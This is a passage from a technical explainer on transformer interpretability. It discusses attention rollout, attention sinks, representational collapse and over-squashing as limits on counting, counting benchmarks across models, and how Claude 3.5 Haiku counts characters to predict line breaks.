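Lee and Clark derive a bound that includes the residual path and shows the same limitation. For a source position s and a destination position d, r layers later, the sensitivity of the destination's state to the source's is at most

C^r · [(I + A) ⋯ (I + A)](d, s)

where the product contains one factor for each layer, with that layer's attention matrix, and C is a constant. An upper bound could exclude a site if it were zero for one of the operands. But because softmax weights are never exactly zero, this one is zero only where the source comes after the destination. The positions it excludes with certainty are therefore the ones that the causal mask already excludes.

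### Attention weight, influence and location

The argument from collapse to the location of computation conflates three things: attention weight, which measures how much one head reads from another position; input influence, which measures how much the output changes when an input token changes; and the site where a component combines the operands. Neither of the first two identifies that site.

Two simple networks show that even complete knowledge of the rollout doesn't determine the site. Both have two attention layers with an MLP after the first, and in both the MLP adds any two operands that it finds in the same state. Positions that don't appear in the table read only themselves:

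| | First attention layer | MLP | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | "20" reads half from "42" and half from itself | Adds at "20" | "=" reads from "20" |
| Network B | "=" reads half from "42" and half from "20" | Adds at "=" | "=" reads itself |

For simplicity, neither network has a residual path. Multiplying the attention matrices gives the last token the same weights in both networks, 1/2 on "42" and 1/2 on "20". Input influence is also the same, since raising either operand by one raises the answer by one. But network A computes 62 at "20", while network B computes it at "=". A real softmax can't produce weights of exactly zero, but it can get arbitrarily close, so the argument still holds. Patching would distinguish the two networks, because after the first MLP the state at "20" determines the answer in network A and has no effect in network B.

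The example also shows why an architecture's bias toward early tokens is a poor guide to how a trained model does arithmetic. An accurate adder must let both operands affect the answer equally, wherever they appear in the prompt. A model that learns to add must therefore overcome any positional bias it started with, at least on the prompts it answers correctly.

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used conductance, a gradient-based method, to estimate how much of each token's contribution to the prediction passes through each layer of four models, including Llama-3-8B. In windows of ten words, the last two positions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the importance in early layers and nearly all of it in the last layer. The first two positions usually accounted for less than 15%, but more than 25% in some early layers of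 Llama-3-8B.

The conductance profiles are compatible with the theorem that early tokens gain influence with depth, because the theorem follows the original inputs through the whole network, while the profiles describe a single layer at a time. Rahimi and colleagues explain that deep layers can rely on recent positions because those positions have already absorbed information from earlier ones. The last layer must favour the last position, since only the state there produces the prediction. The general pattern is consistent with Llama-3-8B gathering operands at the last token. However, Rahimi and colleagues note that conductance doesn't establish causal necessity, and they studied ordinary and scrambled prose, not sums. Shuffling the words hardly changed the profiles, so they reflect a general tendency of the model and can't identify the steps of a particular calculation.

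### Attention sinks

The first token acts as an attention sink in trained models, drawing much of the attention whatever its content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that give it at least 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in Llama 3.1 70B and 78% in Llama 3.1 405B.

Barbero and colleagues argue that this pattern, though it resembles the predicted dominance of the first token, serves nearly the opposite purpose. Every attention layer mixes the states of different tokens, and too much mixing would make them indistinguishable. A head with nothing relevant to read can limit the mixing by putting its weight on a token whose value vector, the vector that the head copies, is very short. The current token's state then passes through nearly unchanged.

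They found a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the shortest value vector in the prompt.

Rollout based only on attention weights gives misleading results for such a head. Suppose a head at "=" gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to "42", and the value vector for "42" is 20 times as long as the first token's. If the first token's value vector has length 1, the operand contributes 2 units to the head's output and the first token contributes 0.9, but rollout would give the first token nine times the operand's weight. For models with rotary encodings, Herasimchyk and colleagues avoid part of this error by including the value vectors and the head's output matrix in their calculation.

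To see how a sink limits mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change affected other positions relatively little when the beginning-of-sequence token was present, but spread much further when it was removed. They also gave the model sums of up to 1,000 terms, in prompts such as "Could you add these numbers 10+06+03+10+08". The states in the last layer stayed much further apart with the beginning-of-sequence token, and the difference grew with the length of the sum. They didn't report whether the answers were right, so the experiment shows that the sink helps keep states distinct but not that it improves addition.

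Removing the token also puts the model into an unfamiliar situation, which may explain some of these effects. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with the token always at the start, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Unfamiliarity may also partly explain the collapse that Mamidanna and colleagues saw when they blocked attention to the first token in Llama-3-8B.

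Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that sinks form at the tokens every other token can reach through the mask, because influence accumulates there. This explains why a mask with several shared prefix tokens produces sinks on all of them. But the mask can't be the whole explanation. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the same causal mask on contexts of different lengths. Those trained on 128-token contexts developed almost no sinks, while those trained on 2,048-token contexts developed strong ones. The mask may determine where a sink can easily form, and the need to limit mixing may determine how strong it becomes.

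### Operands in long texts

The theory is most plausibly relevant to arithmetic because it may affect which operands reach the calculation. In "42+20=", both numbers are within a few positions of the end, and the model can easily retrieve them. In a long report that mentions one expense on the first page, another in the middle and a third on the last, the model has to retrieve all three before it can add them. If it favours both ends of the text, it is most likely to miss the middle expense.

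There is some evidence for each part of this argument. The influence profiles at 2,048 tokens peak at both ends, and the theory reproduces their general shape without using the measured influence. Wu and colleagues also tested retrieval directly in small attention-only networks, which read eight labelled items and then had to give the label of a matching item. Although the match was equally likely to be at any position during training, the trained networks did better when it came early, and this advantage grew with the number of layers.

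The influence profiles have not been linked to mistakes in large models. Language models often retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long text, but Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to their theory for future work. Chowdhury likewise doesn't treat influence as a measure of retrieval accuracy. Average influence may be low in the middle simply because most of the text there is irrelevant to the next word. The peaks at document boundaries show that influence in a trained model can depart from this pattern.

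Sums would be a good way to test the connection, because a wrong answer can reveal which operand was lost. Suppose a long text contains the amounts 42, 23 and 15, and the model must add them to get 80. An experimenter could move the 23 from the beginning to the middle and then to the end, and change nothing else. If the model loses the 23 when it is in the middle, it should tend to answer 57. If it retrieves all three amounts but adds them badly, errors such as 70 or 90 would be more likely, since models often miss by a multiple of 10.

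Patching could then locate the failure. The experimenter would run a prompt in which the 23 is near the end and the model answers correctly, then copy the last token's state just after the layers that transfer the operands into the same position in the failed run. If the later layers can still add, this should restore the answer 80. An operand's position in the text would then affect whether it reaches the last token, but the addition would still happen at that token.

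## Counting: a proved limit on the last token, and how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that concerns longer prompts, whereas the theorem about early tokens concerns deeper models. For certain long sequences, adding one token hardly changes the last token's final state, so a model that has to count the tokens must eventually get some counts wrong.

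Counting differs from a sum like 42+20 because the prompt contains no operands. Each item adds one to the total, but no single item shows how large the total is. Claude 3.5 Haiku nevertheless tracks the number of characters in each line of a text, which it needs to predict where the line will break. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to long runs of the same token, and a line of text is short and varied.

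### One more token in a long sequence

Take a sequence of n tokens, and a second sequence that is the same except that it repeats the last token once more. Write h(L, n) for the last token's state after the final layer in the first sequence, and h*(L, n+1) for the last token's state in the second. For any ε > 0, however small, there is a length n beyond which

‖h(L, n) − h*(L, n+1)‖ < ε

Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, bounded token vectors and a positional encoding whose effect on attention fades to zero with distance. With unlimited precision, a model could still distinguish the two states. But computers round numbers, so beyond some length the two states become the same, and the model must give the same answer to both prompts and get at least one of the counts wrong.

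The reason is that attention computes averages. If a head weights n vectors equally and their average is x̄, adding a further vector v changes the average to

x̄ + (v − x̄) / (n + 1)

One more token therefore shifts the average by an amount of order 1/n. The shift is even smaller if the sequence is mostly copies of v, because x̄ is then already close to v. Suppose a head averages a start marker with value 0 and n items with value 1. The average is n/(n+1), and one more item raises it by 1/((n+1)(n+2)), which is about 0.0076 after 10 items and 0.0001 after 100.

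Many language models use bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. In this format, the averages for 18 and 19 items round to the same number. But if the marker has the value 1 and the items have the value 0, the average is 1/(n+1), and the first neighbouring counts whose averages round to the same number are 189 and 190, because the format is more precise near zero. Both encodings have a limit, but the choice of encoding can change it tenfold.

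The proof repeats the averaging argument in every layer. Both sequences end in the same token, so the residual stream at the last position starts as the same vector in both. Attention adds nearly the same average to each, and the MLP turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs. If the sequences ended in different tokens, the residual connection could keep their final states different.

Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about positional encodings may not hold for rotary encodings, and they leave an exact treatment for later work. In untrained single-layer networks, the states converged with every encoding they tried. In Gemma 7B, a trained model with rotary encodings, adding one more digit to a string of around 50 ones changed the state by an amount close to the limit of machine precision. As the strings grew, this change shrank more slowly for random digits than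 for ones. When the model had to copy a string of ones, commas after every third digit kept the states well apart.

Attention averages over tokens, which makes counting awkward even for short sequences. Without positional encodings or a causal mask, a transformer's states depend only on the proportions of each token, so "10" and "1100" produce the same states. To recover a total, a model needs something that doesn't grow with the sequence, such as the start marker in the example.

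### Paths to the last token

Barbero and colleagues also derived a bound on how strongly the final output state y depends on the input vector x at position s:

‖∂y/∂x(s)‖ ≤ C · Σ (product of the weights along a path)

As in Lee and Clark's bound, the sum covers every path from position s to the last token, with one step per layer, and includes the residual connection. For simplicity, the derivation treats attention weights as fixed.

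With L layers, the number of paths from a token d positions before the end is

(d + L − 1)! / (d! (L − 1)!)

In a 32-layer model, the last token's output can be reached by one path from the last token's input, 32 from the token before it, 528 from the third-last token and 5,984 from the fourth-last. A token near the end therefore has few paths to that output, and its influence can get lost among that of the other tokens. Barbero and colleagues call this over-squashing, a term from research on networks that pass messages along the edges of a graph.

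The paper connects the bound to a copying experiment with Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model at the time. Asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in 0, the model began to answer 1 when the string was about 300 digits long. It found a 0 at the start of the string much more easily, which fits the bound because earlier tokens have more paths to the last position. But a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 also helped a lot. The hint doesn't change the digits, so their positions alone can't explain the failure. It probably works by changing the attention weights, which the bound also includes.

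### How far models can count

Gemini 1.5 also had trouble counting. Barbero and colleagues asked it to add a series of ones, count the ones in a string, count ones mixed with zeros, and count how often a word appeared in a sentence. They asked either for the answer alone or for worked steps. Errors grew rapidly with length, and 100 was by far the most common answer, which suggests that the model often estimated instead of counting.

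*The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy at 4 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion. For longer lists, Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models without tools on sequences such as "a, a, a". They added one item at a time and estimated the length beyond which each model was wrong more often than right. The median limit was 50 items. Claude Opus 4 had the highest, 627, while the newer Claude Fable 5 reached 317. The median for models released in 2026 was 1.6 times that for 2023, although the amount of text models accept had grown about 80-fold.

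Letting models reason before answering made no difference to the median in 77 comparisons. Written reasoning helps with many other tasks because a model can write down an intermediate result and return to where it left off. But Dai and Fan point out that in a row of identical items, a model has no way to match a note to a particular item.

The limit also depends on the symbols. One model counted 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The number of tokens explained little of this variation, so the limit isn't simply a maximum sequence length.

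### Errors that collapse does not explain

Gemini 3.7 Flash often got the last digit right when its count was wrong. Of 47 wrong answers beyond the model's limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. If neighbouring counts had become indistinguishable, the last digit should have gone wrong first. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit, the model was right at 233 of 240 lengths up to 479. However, it wrote a median of 1,800 tokens of reasoning first, so the missing hundred may come from a mistake in the written count.

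*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a clearer exception in small models that answer immediately. When asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Yet linear probes could read the correct count from the last token's state in every layer after the input vectors. In the 1B model, the logit lens's top answer was 12 before the MLP in layer 14 and 8 after it. Setting the responsible MLP's output to zero changed the wrong answer, but this doesn't show that the model would otherwise have counted correctly.

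Adding commas between the words corrected the 3B model's answer. This is weak evidence about the cause of the error, because separators keep states apart and so would also have helped if the cause were collapse. The probes are better evidence, because they could not have recovered different counts from indistinguishable states. They may have recovered the length of the list instead of a count, but the two are equal when every word is "apple".

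Dai and Fan probed six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters for the count. Beyond each model's counting limit, the probe's reading in an early layer still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the reading in the last layer fell. The early layers therefore kept some information about the count that did not reach the output in a usable form.

They also tested where the models use the count. Changing the direction that the probe reads at the last token had almost no effect on the answer. Changing it at all the item positions from the middle layers onwards shifted the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the count. In another test, they replaced the states of the last eight to twelve items, in all but the earliest layers, with those from a different sequence, then continued the list. For example, if the other sequence had 30 items and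 the list continued with five more, a full transfer would give 35. The count transferred fully 10 times out of 13 with gpt-oss-20b, 9 out of 20 with Gemma 4 26B and 7 out of 18 with gpt-oss-120b. These models evidently store a running count at the items and can continue from it.

### Knowing when to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of counting that language models get much more practice at. Source code, emails and scanned articles often have lines of limited width, so a model continuing such text must predict a newline whenever the next word won't fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model adapted to the width by the third line.

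In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the word "called". The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten more, including the space before it. That would bring the line to 52 characters, so Haiku predicts a newline, with a probability of 0.79.

To do this, the model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. The prompt contains none of these numbers, because a token is just an index in the vocabulary and doesn't encode its own length. The researchers first searched for the quantities with probes and patches but made little progress, partly because they didn't expect the line width to be represented only at the newline tokens. They then used an attribution graph to identify which quantities to look for.

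### A count at every position

Haiku forms a character count at every token position, mostly in its first two layers. At each position, several attention heads attend to earlier tokens in the line and estimate the total from scratch. Unlike the models that continued from a transplanted count, Haiku doesn't seem to add to the previous token's total.

The heads can use the input vectors of the tokens, which already reflect how many characters each token has. At the start of a line, a counting head puts its attention on the preceding newline, which serves as an attention sink. After s tokens, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of r. A token has about four characters on average, so the head's output corresponds to roughly

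- 4s characters while it attends only to the newline
- 4(s + r) characters once it no longer attends to the newline.

A head with s = 4 and r = 8 would thus indicate about 16 characters early in the line and 48 later on, changing gradually in between. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The newline acts like the start marker in the averaging example, since the share of attention it keeps shows how much text has followed it.

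One such head gives only a crude estimate, but the heads have different values of s and r. The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding six heads from the second layer, which refine the estimate, raises the R² to 0.97.

### Why the count lies on a curve

Although a linear probe reads the count after these layers with an R² of 0.985, Gurnee and colleagues found that the average states for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and that six dimensions capture 95% of the variation. They also found ten features that divide the curve into overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, with about two active at a time.

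If the model placed 150 counts evenly along a straight line, some states would be 150 times as long as others, and layer normalisation would remove most of that difference. Giving each count its own dimension would use up much of the residual stream. A curve in a few dimensions keeps the states at similar lengths and still separates neighbouring counts. The separation is imperfect, since probes that choose among the 150 counts typically miss by about five characters.

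The curve also makes it possible to compare two counts. A circle is simpler than Haiku's actual curve but shows the principle. Suppose a count of i characters has the angle θi and a line width of k characters has the angle θk, with θ small enough that the numbers don't go all the way round. A head can rotate the count by a fixed angle θε before comparing the two, which gives the attention score

cos(θ(k − i − ε))

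The score is highest when ε characters remain (k − i = ε), whatever the line width. If the model stored both numbers along straight lines, the score would depend on the product i · k, which does not peak at a particular difference.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku whose weight matrices perform this kind of rotation, and called them boundary heads. At the current token, these heads compare the character count with the line width stored at an earlier newline, and attend strongly to that newline when the end of the line is near. One of these heads can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but three heads with different values of ε can do so together.

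Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, a classifier using such a boundary ranks a position before a newline above another position 91% of the time.

### Changing the count inside Haiku

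Gurnee and colleagues first tested the account by removing the dimensions that contain the character count from the model's states at one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere.

In a second test, they changed the count in the "aluminum" example from 42 to other values. With μ(c) for the average state over all tokens with a count of c, the edited state is

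h′ = h − μ(42) + μ(c)

They made this edit in three early layers at "called", and changed the count at the word before it to match. The edit changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted it to the six dimensions of the curve. As in Yan's edits to single digits, the averaging makes it unlikely that the edit worked by bringing in other content. Changing the estimate of the remaining characters in a similar way also controlled whether the model broke the line.

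The third test changed the prompt instead of the states. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to code. The researchers predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disturb the model's estimate. The insertion disrupted the newline prediction, even though the line length stayed the same. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most had a moderate effect, while a few related to code had a large one. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the previous newline also tended to lower the probability of a newline more.

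This is unusually complete evidence of how a model processes a number. The edits show that the model uses the count and the distance to the end of the line, and the weights of the boundary heads show how it computes the distance from the count. But the researchers did not establish how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles next words that span more than one token. The detailed evidence comes from one closed model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the newline test on open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model performs.

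### Why a line of text escapes the limit

Haiku's counting is consistent with the collapse theorem because the theorem's conditions aren't met. The theorem applies to sequences that grow without limit, but a 150-character line has only about 35 tokens, and the count restarts at every newline. The theorem also compares sequences that differ only in a repeated last token. In prose, successive tokens are usually different words, and the residual connection carries that difference forward.

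The assumption that positional information fades with distance barely applies over such a short range. A few tokens after the newline, the counting heads change what they attend to, so they can still tell these distances apart. They also attend to one newline or a small window of tokens, so a single token's contribution does not shrink to 1/n, where n is the length of the document. Finally, a rough count is enough for most line breaks. If 30 characters remain, an error of five rarely matters.

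Keeping a count at every position does not by itself prevent collapse. The causal mask makes each position the last token of the text up to that point, so the theorem applies to its state too. If Haiku meets the theorem's assumptions, its counts would also become indistinguishable in a long enough line of one repeated token. A running count works here because the lines are short.

Short sums are even further from the theorem's conditions. "42+20=" and "43+20=" have the same number of tokens and differ in an operand, not in how often the last token appears. Under the theorem, a model could add at "20" or at "=", in any layer where both operands are available. Even for a long count, the theorem limits only which totals the last token's final state can distinguish, and that limit is the same wherever the model counts.
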